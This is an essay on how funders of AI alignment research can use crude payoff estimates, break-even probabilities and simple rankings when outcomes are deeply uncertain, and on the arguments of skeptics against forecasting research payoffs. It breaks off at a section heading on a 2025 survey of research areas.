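# Acting on crude payoff estimates when research outcomes are deeply uncertain

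## The funding decision and the case against forecasting research

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their builders and users intend. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. Some of the work yields results within months, such as tests of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Other work seeks a basic understanding of AI systems that nobody has yet, and even its supporters cannot say when or whether it will succeed. Money and talent are limited, so funders have to choose which work to support, and researchers have to choose which to spend their careers on. It is hard to see how anyone could choose without some guess about which work will prove useful.

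Predictive skepticism is the view that nobody can predict the payoff times of immature research well enough for the predictions to guide choices. Many people hold this view, and it has serious arguments behind it, some older than the field of alignment. A concrete decision makes it easier to judge how far these arguments apply.

### A funder with $10 million

A research agenda is a line of research with a stated goal and a plan for reaching it. Suppose a funder with $10 million must choose between two agendas. Agenda A is applied work that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It returns one unit of value for every $1 million, so the whole budget buys 10 units. Agenda C is conceptual work toward a mathematical theory of how neural networks generalize, which would explain why a network behaves as it does on inputs unlike any in its training data. C costs the whole $10 million and returns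 50 units if it succeeds before the deadline, and nothing otherwise.

The unit is arbitrary and equals the benefit of $1 million of testing. The example also ignores that returns to testing would fall as the easy tests ran out, and that an incomplete theory might be worth something. These simplifications leave one unknown, the chance that C succeeds in time.

"Succeeds" means that C produces a payoff, a result that someone can use to make AI systems safer. Publications and partial progress do not count, so C could publish many admired papers on toy networks and still have a payoff of zero.

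The deadline is the uncertain date after which a payoff comes too late to matter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses three possible dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. If that automation marks the deadline, a theory that takes twelve years from 2026 would arrive in 2038, in time only for the last date. Forethought accordingly rates strategies that take a long time to produce results as most valuable if advanced AI is far off, and adds that postponing such work sometimes has drawbacks. The funder is therefore unsure both when the theory will arrive and when it will be needed.

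Two terms from decision theory turn this into arithmetic. A prior is a probability distribution that someone writes down before seeing the evidence in question. Before reading C's first progress report, for instance, the funder might write "10 percent success, 90 percent failure". Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If p is the chance that C succeeds before the deadline, then

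expected value of C = p × 50 + (1 − p) × 0 = 50p.

C is worth 5 units if p is 10 percent, half of what A returns, and 20 units if p is 40 percent, twice what A returns. Two well-informed people could easily make those two guesses and give the entire budget to different options. Both numbers are crude estimates, meaning guesses about payoff that may be wrong by a factor of several, whether stated as a rank, a range or a number. The skeptic objects that nobody is justified in putting a number on p.

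### Is alignment preparadigmatic?

Skeptics often base their case on the field's immaturity, usually describing it as "preparadigmatic". The term goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. For Kuhn, a paradigm is an approach that a scientific community has accepted as its model for solving problems. An approach becomes a paradigm by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. A field is preparadigmatic if it has not yet accepted a paradigm or agreed on its problems, methods or standards of success.

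Alignment researchers disagree about what follows from the label. Some infer that they should spend a lot of effort explaining to one another how they frame the problem, until a shared framing emerges. In Kuhn's account, however, a field converges when somebody solves a problem that the rival schools also care about, and discussion alone would not be enough.

They also disagree about whether the label still fits. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a long-held hope that the field would become paradigmatic and then move much faster, and calls that hope "basically dead". Wentworth sees some paradigms forming, but around problems that are easy to work on instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. The essay largely assumes this diagnosis and concedes that many in the field would reject it.

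The word seems more useful for describing individual agendas than alignment as a whole. People who test models for dangerous capabilities share a rough idea of what a good test looks like and can check one another's results. Nobody has settled what would count as an adequate theory of generalization, so experts might dispute whether C had succeeded even after the $10 million is spent. Skepticism about forecasting therefore applies much more strongly to C than to A.

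### The skeptic's premises

The case against estimating C's chances has four premises:

1. C pays off only if someone makes discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Nobody can know the content of those discoveries in advance.
3. There is no agreed class of similar cases from which to read off a success rate.
4. Feedback is too rare to train anyone's judgment.

C clearly depends on new discoveries. A depends on them far less, because a competent team can write another round of tests with methods it already has.

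The claim about content comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future. Richard McDonough's *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (2021) sets out the five-step argument from Popper's preface. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. No rational or scientific method can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history. This means there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism, which aimed to produce one, fails. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the population trends and farming knowledge of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

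The argument depends on the step about knowledge. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, people today cannot already know what they will learn only tomorrow. He also offered a formal proof in a later book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes it as showing that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict its own future states of knowledge. A related version of the argument concerns concepts. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, gives the example of someone in 1901 who predicts the general theory of relativity. To specify the theory, that person would have needed Einstein's field equations, and then there would have been nothing left to discover. Likewise, anyone who could write out the central theorem of C today would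 have no need to fund C.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but that does not show how much such knowledge there will be or rule out successful guesses about it. The article also mentions, but does not rely on, the milder reply that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television with no idea how to build a set.

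The milder reply is the one that matters to a funder. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher is as pessimistic as Popper about foreseeing the content of science, and holds that Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without learning the science from the ground up. But in *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) sees no inherent difficulty in predicting *that* a certain discovery will occur, only in predicting what it will be. He adds that the more detailed an estimate is, the less secure it is. Someone who judges a tree to be about 25 feet tall can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and surer still that it is between 15 and 35. The funder's question about C is at the vague end of that scale, since it is about whether some adequate theory will appear before some date, not what the theory will contain.

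Popper's argument permits conditional social predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", which economists make and test. That permission does not cover a funder's estimate that "if we spend $10 million, C has a 10 percent chance", even though it also begins with an "if". Popper excluded developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and C's success consists entirely of new knowledge. The funder has a better defense, which is that the 10 percent expresses how unsure they are. They are not trying to derive C's future from scientific laws, which Popper showed to be hopeless.

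Vaden Masrani (2021) has already used Popper's argument against AI forecasts, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a critique of the view that the far future should dominate present decisions. Masrani contends that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while forecasts about advanced AI rest on trends, which can stop at any time. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that the two problems differ only in degree. Either way, Masrani denies that all predictions are equally useless and confines the attack to long-term predictions about the human species, which are much broader than a prediction about whether a ten-year research program will work.

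The remaining premises concern evidence rather than logic, and they are more damaging. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) examine forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. They point out that most risk estimates come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one at hand. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and the choice of data might change the estimate by about 20 percent. For geopolitical events, it is less clear which past cases are similar. They think AI extinction has no real reference class. There is also no trustworthy theory from which to calculate the risk. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts, and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones.

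In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023) combined and interpreted candidate classes in different ways and got priors for human extinction from advanced AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A funder evaluating C would face a smaller version of the same problem. To use invented figures, one adviser might compare C with ambitious mathematical programs in general and estimate 3 percent, while another might compare it with theories that came after a working technology, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine, and estimate 30 percent. C would be worth 1.5 units on the first estimate and 15 on the second, so the choice of comparison would decide whether C ranks above or below A, which is worth 10.

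The analogy with extinction is limited, though, because humanity has never gone extinct but has started and finished a great many research programs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the absence of a reference class a matter of degree, and C is much closer to ordinary cases than extinction is. C's advisers have too many reference classes to choose from, which is a less serious problem than having none.

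Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how little feedback a forecasting record can provide by imagining two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a figure below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. That result concerns errors about very unlikely events. Funders of agendas like C mostly care about chances of 5 or 30 percent, where track records are more informative but still reveal little. Suppose a funder backs ten independent agendas like C and all ten fail. This would happen about 60 percent of the time if each had a 5 percent chance of success (0.95 to the tenth power), and about 35 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance. Ten straight failures, which might take a decade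 or two to observe, therefore favor 5 percent over 10 percent by a factor of only 1.7. They favor 5 percent over 20 percent by a factor of about 5.6, so a record of that length can expose a wildly optimistic forecaster but is too short to fine-tune anyone's estimates.

The feedback funders do get may also mislead them. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two hypothetical newcomers with short grants. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly concludes after some months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. Bob takes on an easier one, has something tangible to show, and keeps his funding. Outsiders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but the effect of his work on humanity's prospects is very hard to measure. Wentworth grants that the easy problem could turn out to be the right one. But a funder who learns from cases like these becomes good at judging who will produce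 output, which is different from judging whose work will have a high payoff.

### Three conclusions that skeptics run together

People who accept these premises draw at least three different conclusions from them, often without marking where one gives way to the next.

| Conclusion | What it means for Agenda C | Premises that support it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accurate dates | Nobody can name the year in which the theory will arrive | C depends on undiscovered results; nobody can know their content | Very little |
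| No ranking better than chance | A coin would order C and its rivals as well as any expert | No agreed reference class; rare feedback | Evidence that nothing visible today goes with later success |
| No use of estimates at all | The funder should choose without any guess about C's chances | None of the four by itself | A way of choosing that does better without estimates |

The skeptic has the better argument about dates. A schedule for C would have to list the obstacles to reaching the theory, and nobody has thought of some of them yet. Few defenders of crude estimates need to deny this.

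The claim about ranking is much stronger, and philosophy cannot establish it. A person who has no idea what a discovery will look like can still have reason to think one agenda is more likely than another to produce it, because its team is stronger or its plan has fewer unsolved steps. To show that such reasons are worthless, a skeptic would need studies that compare people's predictions with results and find that the reasons don't correlate with success. The lack of an agreed reference class also hurts some rankings more than others. If the funder were comparing five conceptual agendas, a more pessimistic class would lower the estimates for all five and might leave their order intact, but a change of class can reverse the order of unlike options, such as C and A.

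Most replies to predictive skepticism dispute the inference from "nobody can date the payoff" to "leave the estimates out", which assumes that an estimate has to be accurate to be useful. Suppose the funder guesses that C has a 2 percent chance of success, and the guess could be too low by a factor of five. Even at 10 percent, C is worth only 5 units, so A is still the better choice. If the guess is instead 15 percent and could be off by a factor of two either way, C is worth anything from 3.75 to 15 units, and the estimate does not settle the choice. Whether a crude estimate helps therefore depends on the decision, and a blanket rule against such estimates would exclude them even when they are accurate enough to decide it.

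The jump also assumes that the funder has a better option than estimating. The $10 million will go to A, go to C, or stay in the bank, and refusing to estimate does not make any of those the neutral choice. Daniel made a similar argument against Popper's admirers. He said that social, economic and technological development are all "impossible to predict" in Popper's sense, and it hardly follows that people should do nothing about them. A skeptic can answer that some rule that ignores probabilities, such as funding only work with visible results, does better on average than bad guesses do. That might be true, but it is also a claim about which agendas tend to succeed, so it needs the kind of evidence that the skeptic says nobody has.

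Narayanan and Kapoor object to AI extinction forecasts as a basis for public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people cannot simply reject. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation choosing between A and C is a private decision-maker, and it restricts nobody. The objection has more force against a government agency that funds research, since the agency has to justify its spending to taxpayers, though giving a grant is very different from prohibiting something.

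### Confident pessimism has the same problem

The fact that nobody can foresee success does not justify moving money away from research like C, though skeptics of forecasting often argue that it does. Someone who cannot know what future discoveries will be also cannot know that the needed ones will fail to appear. Setting p at zero is still an estimate, and it is more exact than setting p at 40 percent.

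Even experts close to a breakthrough have made this mistake. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Rescher notes that after the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan judged it highly improbable that there was any appreciable subatomic energy to tap. Masrani argues that trends can stop and that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, and gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The opposite prediction, that AGI will not arrive in that time, should be just as nonsensical by Masrani's own premises.

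Popper's argument does not apply to Wentworth's pessimism about the field, which is based on how funders and newcomers behave now, something anyone can check. Stories like Wright's are also a biased sample, because people retell the pessimistic forecasts that failed and forget the many that came true. These stories are a reason to keep p above zero, but they can't be used to tell whether C's chance is 2 percent or 40 percent, and those two figures lead to opposite funding decisions.

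## Working out what a budget already assumes

The funder has to do something with the $10 million, so its decision about C may rest on an unstated estimate. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, discussing how to prioritize problems of unknown difficulty, observes that people who make such decisions already judge implicitly when the work is worthwhile, and that some of those judgments may be mistaken. If he is right, someone who refuses to estimate C's chances still acts on an estimate but loses the chance to examine it.

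### Grace's argument for estimating

The researcher Katja Grace (2011), in *Estimation is the best we have*, a short essay that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours later republished, answers a common pattern of objection: a proposal assumes that people can measure X, but X is very hard to measure, so we should do something else. Her answer has four steps:

1. The aim is to improve X. For the funder, X is the value of the safety research that arrives in time.
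2. A critic recommends a strategy that ignores estimates of X, because X is so hard to estimate.
3. If the critic shares the aim, they must expect this strategy to produce more X than acting on the best available estimate would.
4. That expectation is itself an estimate of X. The critic has therefore proposed what they believe is a better way of estimating X, and has given no reason to do without estimates.

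Grace imagines a chief executive who tells shareholders that nobody can know exactly how much each action will raise the company's value, and suggests making sure meetings end on time instead. Punctuality is easier to measure, but shareholders care about it only if it makes the company worth more.

The argument applies only where X is a large part of what the decision-maker cares about. Someone who wants to know a short distance can reasonably reject triangulation because angles are hard to measure. They don't care about the angles themselves, and a ruler gives the distance directly. Similarly, a government agency may fund research to train graduate students or spread money across regions, and it can pursue those aims without an opinion about C's payoff.

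Even when payoff is the only aim, the fourth step proves less than it seems to, because the critic may have expectations about a general rule but not about any particular agenda. Suppose a foundation always funds the applicants with the best records because it believes that strong researchers find useful problems. It expects the rule to produce good results on average, but may have no opinion about C. By Grace's argument, the foundation has to defend the rule by its results, but it does not have to put a number on C. Defending the rule this way is still useful, because the rule covers many grants and so leaves much more evidence than C ever will.

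### The break-even probability

A funder who wants to know what a decision about C assumes can work backward from the decision. First, list the options, including keeping the money. Next, value each alternative, and value C on the assumption that it succeeds. Then solve for the break-even probability, the chance of success at which C is exactly as good as the best alternative use of the money. If B is the value of the best alternative and V is the value of success, then

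p × V = B, so the break-even probability is B / V = 10 / 50 = 20 percent.

If a funder maximizes expected value, funding C implies that they put the chance at 20 percent or higher, and declining it implies 20 percent or lower.

The funder now only has to judge whether C's chance is above or below 20 percent, and a crude estimate can be enough for that.

The threshold depends on the other inputs, which are also guesses:

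| Assumption | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Success is worth half as much | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| Success is worth twice as much | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Easy tests run out, so A returns only 6 units | 6 / 50 | 12% |
| The funder finds a third option worth 15 units | 15 / 50 | 30% |
| A failed C still leaves tools worth 2 units | (10 − 2) / (50 − 2) | about 17% |

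Two people who both give C a 15 percent chance will therefore disagree about funding it if one values success at 50 units and the other at 100. They differ on how much a theory of generalization would help, so arguing more about C's odds would not resolve the dispute.

### What a choice shows about beliefs

An outsider who reads a budget in this way learns only an upper or lower limit on the chance of success the funder assumes. Declining C is consistent with a chance of zero or of 19 percent. A series of choices would reveal more. A funder who would take C if success were worth 50 units, but not if it were worth 40, must put the chance between 20 and 25 percent. The classic economic theory of inferring preferences from choices assumes a series of this kind, but the economist Charles Manski points out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers rarely have such data about one person.

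Manski's larger complaint is that choices depend on both beliefs and values. He gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six types of proposer. Each type is either selfish or equally concerned with both players' payoffs, and holds one of three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types.

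Grants are ambiguous in the same way. A funder who values C's success at 50 units and gives it a 25 percent chance expects 12.5 units from it. Another who values success at 200 units and gives it a 6 percent chance expects 12. Both prefer C to A, and nobody could tell from their grants which of them thinks C is more likely to succeed. Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices.

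Many budgets do not come from estimates of payoff. According to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), science agencies typically base their decisions on a simple average of peer reviewers' scores. A funder might also back C because a gifted mathematician is available, because its staff find the subject interesting, because it funded C last year, or because C won a lottery. Explicit calculation is uncommon even among funders who often talk about probabilities. The Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, used back-of-the-envelope calculations for only a minority of its grants, according to a statement cited in The Violet Hour's blog essay *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*.

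If A is worth 10 units and success at C is worth 50, funding C is the better choice only if its chance of success is at least 20 percent. This is true however these funders reached their decisions, and it doesn't mean that any of them believes C has a 20 percent chance. A foundation that funded C out of habit can ask whether it would defend that figure.

### Explicit numbers and unaided judgment

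Grace allows that people might assess probabilities better without stating them. For instance, someone deciding how well to prepare for nuclear war might do better by thinking through scenarios than by naming a probability. She had heard no evidence for this, and adds that if it were true, it would probably make sense to convert the scenario-based judgments into numbers and combine them with other information.

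The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues for using invented numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, a 2013 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He describes a student who refuses to guess the chance that a computer will break down in a given month. Suppose the student had guessed 5 percent and the truth was 20 percent. The student would be off by a factor of four but still right that computers seldom break. Alexander suggests comparing the guess with a random number between 0 and 100. The guess misses by 15 percentage points, while the random number would miss by 34 on average.

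But in a yes-or-no decision, a guess can be closer to the truth than a random number and still do worse. Suppose C's true chance is 30 percent and the funder guesses 7.5 percent, again too low by a factor of four. The guess is below the 20 percent threshold, so the funder wrongly chooses A. A random number would be above the threshold 80 percent of the time, and so lead to the right choice that often. A funder whose guesses are consistently too low could do worse than someone tossing a coin.

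Alexander's defense therefore depends on his condition that the insight behind the number is "sane". Having to estimate does not guarantee that it is. Someone calling a coin toss also has to guess, and the guess contains no information about how the coin will land.

Alexander also argues that rough numbers can beat intuition, which is a harder test than beating chance. His main example is a problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1 percent of the women have cancer, the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and 9.6 percent of healthy women get a false alarm. A woman who tests positive then has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but most doctors put it at about 80 percent. If a doctor forgot how common the disease is and guessed 3 percent, Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would give about 20 percent, which is much closer to the correct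 answer.

The doctor does well because she knows the other two inputs and has a theorem for combining all three. The funder's whole calculation for C is p × 50, and p comes straight from intuition. The arithmetic cannot correct p, but it can correct how the funder weighs the chance of success against the stakes. Alexander cites an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A funder with similar instincts might treat a success worth 500 units much like one worth 50, although the break-even probability would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent.

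But Alexander recommends consulting intuition as well as the numbers. Someone who relies only on calculations could end up giving everything they own to a cult because it offers a tiny probability of an enormous reward, and intuition is good for avoiding such mistakes.

The Violet Hour adds that people sometimes assign probabilities too early. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck should calculate what an opponent might be holding, but someone who has never heard of card games should first ask what everyone at the table is doing. C's advisers may be closer to the newcomer, because they have no agreed standard for success. If their estimates differ widely, they may be imagining different theories, and a funder who averages the figures won't find out. The Violet Hour warns that a community used to stating probabilities can start to care more about choosing the right number than about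 asking the right question.

### Consistency, criticism and keeping score

Explicit estimates are most clearly useful when a funder compares several decisions. Suppose that next year the funder has another $10 million, still has A available, and turns down a second theory project whose success would be worth 100 units. Funding C was right only if its chance of success is at least 20 percent, and rejecting the second project was right only if that project's chance is at most 10 percent. To defend both decisions by expected value, the funder must think C is at least twice as likely to succeed as the second project. If they would call the two about equally likely to succeed, they have made a mistake or have a reason they did not state.

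Tammy Tengs and several colleagues made a much larger comparison of this kind in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), which gathered cost estimates for 587 safety measures in the United States. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the median measure for controlling toxic substances cost $2.8 million, almost 150 times as much. In a follow-up study, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham concluded that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money on more cost-effective measures.

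The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) found in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that much of this money did not exist. The follow-up study included 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 into effect. Yet Tengs said the study had assumed zero implementation for just 20 of its 185 measures, so she and Graham must have treated at least 59 of the other 79 environmental measures as partly or fully in force when no agency required them. Tengs replied that, according to experts, some measures might have been in use without a regulation. Heinzerling thought it very unlikely that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. She also pointed out that agencies had often rejected costly controls because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, so actual policy was more consistent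 than the list of measures suggested. Anyone inferring a funder's assumptions should likewise start from the grants it paid for and leave out proposals it merely considered.

Heinzerling could make this criticism because Tengs had published figures and cited the studies behind them, so she could check whether each rule existed. But Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they had counted as implemented, and Heinzerling's requests for that information went unanswered, so she could not trace the error further. A funder who gives C a 25 percent chance of success, without giving reasons or defining success, is not much easier to criticize than one who calls C "promising".

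Stated probabilities also let a funder check its judgment later. If it gives each of 40 independent projects a 25 percent chance of success, it should expect about ten successes. If those estimates are right, the chance of two or fewer is about 1 in 1,000. No funder will ever see 40 results from agendas as large as C, so it would also have to score its predictions about smaller grants, and skill at predicting those might not carry over to C.

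### Anchoring and false precision

A written number can distort the judgment of everyone who sees it, because people tend to start from a given figure and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65.

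Scientists judging research seem less susceptible to anchoring. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects*, asked 12,041 authors to rate, from 1 to 100, papers they had cited. Some first had to say whether their rating was higher or lower than their questionnaire access code, a random number. A code ten points higher raised the average rating by about 1 point, or by 0.7 points if the authors knew the code served as an anchor. Authors who knew the paper well were no less affected. If anchors affected probability estimates to the same degree, which the study did not test, changing an arbitrary first figure for C from 5 to 25 percent would raise an adviser's estimate by about 2 percentage points, enough to matter only to advisers already close to the threshold.

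Colleagues' numbers have a larger effect, partly because colleagues may have relevant knowledge. Lane, Teplitskiy et al. (2021, *Conservatism Gets Funded*) ran experiments in two real grant competitions at a US medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Most evaluators gave a score on an eight- or nine-point scale, saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by about 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by about 0.45.

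Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism has more influence than praise, which would be bad for a risky agenda like C. But the difference was much smaller (0.63 against 0.56) among evaluators whose original scores were near the middle of the scale, and only they could have seen either lower or higher scores. The evidence that other people's scores matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that low scores matter more than high ones. A funder can avoid much of the problem by collecting every adviser's estimate before showing anyone the others.

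Advisers might also cling to their own first estimates. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this tendency in which 108 researchers reviewed a fake paper. One group saw an animated chart of the results. The other saw the chart frozen at a frame that showed almost no improvement, and rated the paper's evaluation lower. The experimenters then blamed a technical error, showed these reviewers the full animation and let them revise their scores. The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the first group. This is encouraging, but the reviewers had a clear reason to change their minds. A progress report on C will seldom be so clear, and an adviser who has publicly estimated 25 percent could easily read a mixed report as confirmation.

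False precision is a separate problem because it misleads readers about how much the estimator knows. James Goulding, commenting on Alexander's essay, objected that "a 0.05 probability" of a computer breaking down sounds like a figure from a technical manual, whereas "a fairly small chance" makes it plain that the speaker has not investigated. Alexander agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers. Another commenter wanted everyone who invents a number to find out which values would change the decision, which amounts to calculating the break-even probability. A third replied that requiring this would discourage people from using numbers at all, and that this would be worse.

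The requirement is easy to meet for C, because the funder can state the guess, its uncertainty and the threshold together: "We guess 25 percent, it could easily be 10 or 40, and C needs 20 percent to beat testing." Readers can then see that the guess favors C and that the funder could easily be wrong.

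## Ranking research agendas without exact numbers

A funder who distrusts any percentage for C may still be willing to give an ordinal ranking, which orders agendas from best to worst without specifying how much better each one is. A ranking is easier to produce than a probability but harder than a list of priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, opens with such a list, grouped by policy area and without scores or ranks. Filtering weapons-related text out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA both appear under biological and chemical security, so a funder who can afford only one of them cannot use the list to choose between them.

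### A ranking procedure

Health researchers have an established routine for this, the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Experts propose research ideas and then score them independently against criteria that a small group has fixed beforehand. A similar procedure for alignment agendas has five steps:

1. Fix the budget and the deadline.
2. Rate each agenda's importance and tractability separately.
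3. Compare the agendas in pairs.
4. Sort them into a few bins.
5. Record where the raters disagreed.

Ranking research agendas starts with setting the budget and deadline, because they can change the order. An agenda that would achieve little with $1 million and two years might be the best choice for someone with $100 million and fifteen years. The health panel behind *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* limited its scope to low- and middle-income countries and the next ten years before asking for ideas.

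Importance is how much a success would help, and tractability is how much progress a fixed budget would buy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the severity of various AI risks, but not the feasibility of reducing them. The resulting ranking shows which risks worry experts most, but not where a funder's money would help.

Suppose three more teams each ask the funder for $10 million. D would build software that monitors AI agents at work. E would study how language models reason by examining their internal computations. F would improve the filters that keep harmful material out of training data. The funder's advisers rate all five agendas from 1 to 5 (these ratings are invented):

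| Agenda | Importance | Tractability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, testing for dangerous capabilities | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| D, monitoring agents | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| E, how models reason | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| C, theory of generalization | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| F, data filters | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Five agendas make ten pairs. Four are easy to rank because one agenda is at least as good on both importance and tractability and better on one of them: A beats D and F, D beats F, and E beats C. In each of the other six, one agenda is more important and the other is more tractable, so the funder can ask which it would choose if it could fund only one. The answers also expose mistakes. For example, preferring C to A and A to E implies preferring C to E, but the ratings rank E above C.

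People are less consistent at this than they might expect. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine of the foundation's grants. Most did so twice, once with an app that showed grants in pairs and once by comparing each grant with a reference grant. The two 90 percent intervals that a person gave for the same grant often did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, different participants' estimates mostly did overlap. Sempere counts this as a weak sign of accuracy, since the participants might have pooled their knowledge or just yielded to the group. One person's interval for a grant also ran from 0.1 to 1,000, so other estimates could easily overlap with it. Six researchers who compared 15 documents for *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (EA is effective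 altruism) were similarly inconsistent, and four of them also took part in Sempere's experiment.

When judgments are this noisy, the funder can sort agendas into bins, which takes less precision than a complete ranking. The funder might put A in the top bin, D and E in the middle, and C and F at the bottom. Bins also save work on long lists. A list of 105 agendas contains 5,460 pairs, but sorting it into five bins of 21 leaves 1,050 pairs within the bins. Sempere suggests then comparing the bins by their best members.

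Raters should keep their individual scores as well as the averages. A 1 and a 5 have the same average as two 3s, but they suggest that one rater knows something the other doesn't, and the funder should ask what it is.

### Why equal weights do well

The sum in the table gives importance and tractability equal weight. Equal weights often work even though they look arbitrary, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared several ways of combining the same information into a prediction, and measured each by its correlation with the actual outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The fitted weights came from regression, which finds the best weights for one set of cases. The figures show how well those weights did on new cases.

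| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted outcomes better than the judges in all four rows and better than fitted weights in three, though two of those three rows concern the same 90 students. Fitted weights did better in the row where data were plentiful, with 861 patients and 11 test scores. The judges' 0.19 in the last row is less reliable, because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes said that fitting weights requires 15 to 20 past cases for every variable. To fit weights for importance and tractability, a funder would therefore need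 30 to 40 finished agendas with known payoffs, and no funder of alignment research has those.

Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the result. If X and Y are standardized (put on a common scale) and uncorrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different variable. Weights matter more when X and Y are negatively correlated, as they are on a shortlist where the most important problems are also the hardest. If the correlation between X and Y is r, the two sums correlate at (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), which is 0.50 when r is −0.5. In the invented example, doubling the weight on importance ties E with A, and doubling the weight on tractability moves C to last place. A is first or tied for first under all three weightings.

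Dawes cautioned that someone still has to choose the right variables and know whether more of each is better or worse, tasks at which he thought experts excel. He described how the Denver police chose a new bullet after a public dispute in which each side backed its favorite. Two researchers asked policymakers which properties mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that stopped attackers better and caused less injury than the one in use. Funders can divide the work the same way by deciding what counts as important and leaving judgments of tractability to specialists.

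However, the analogy with research agendas is imperfect, because Dawes's variables were mostly test scores, grades and similar measurements, while we can only guess how important a theory of generalization is.

### The 2025 survey of 105 research areas

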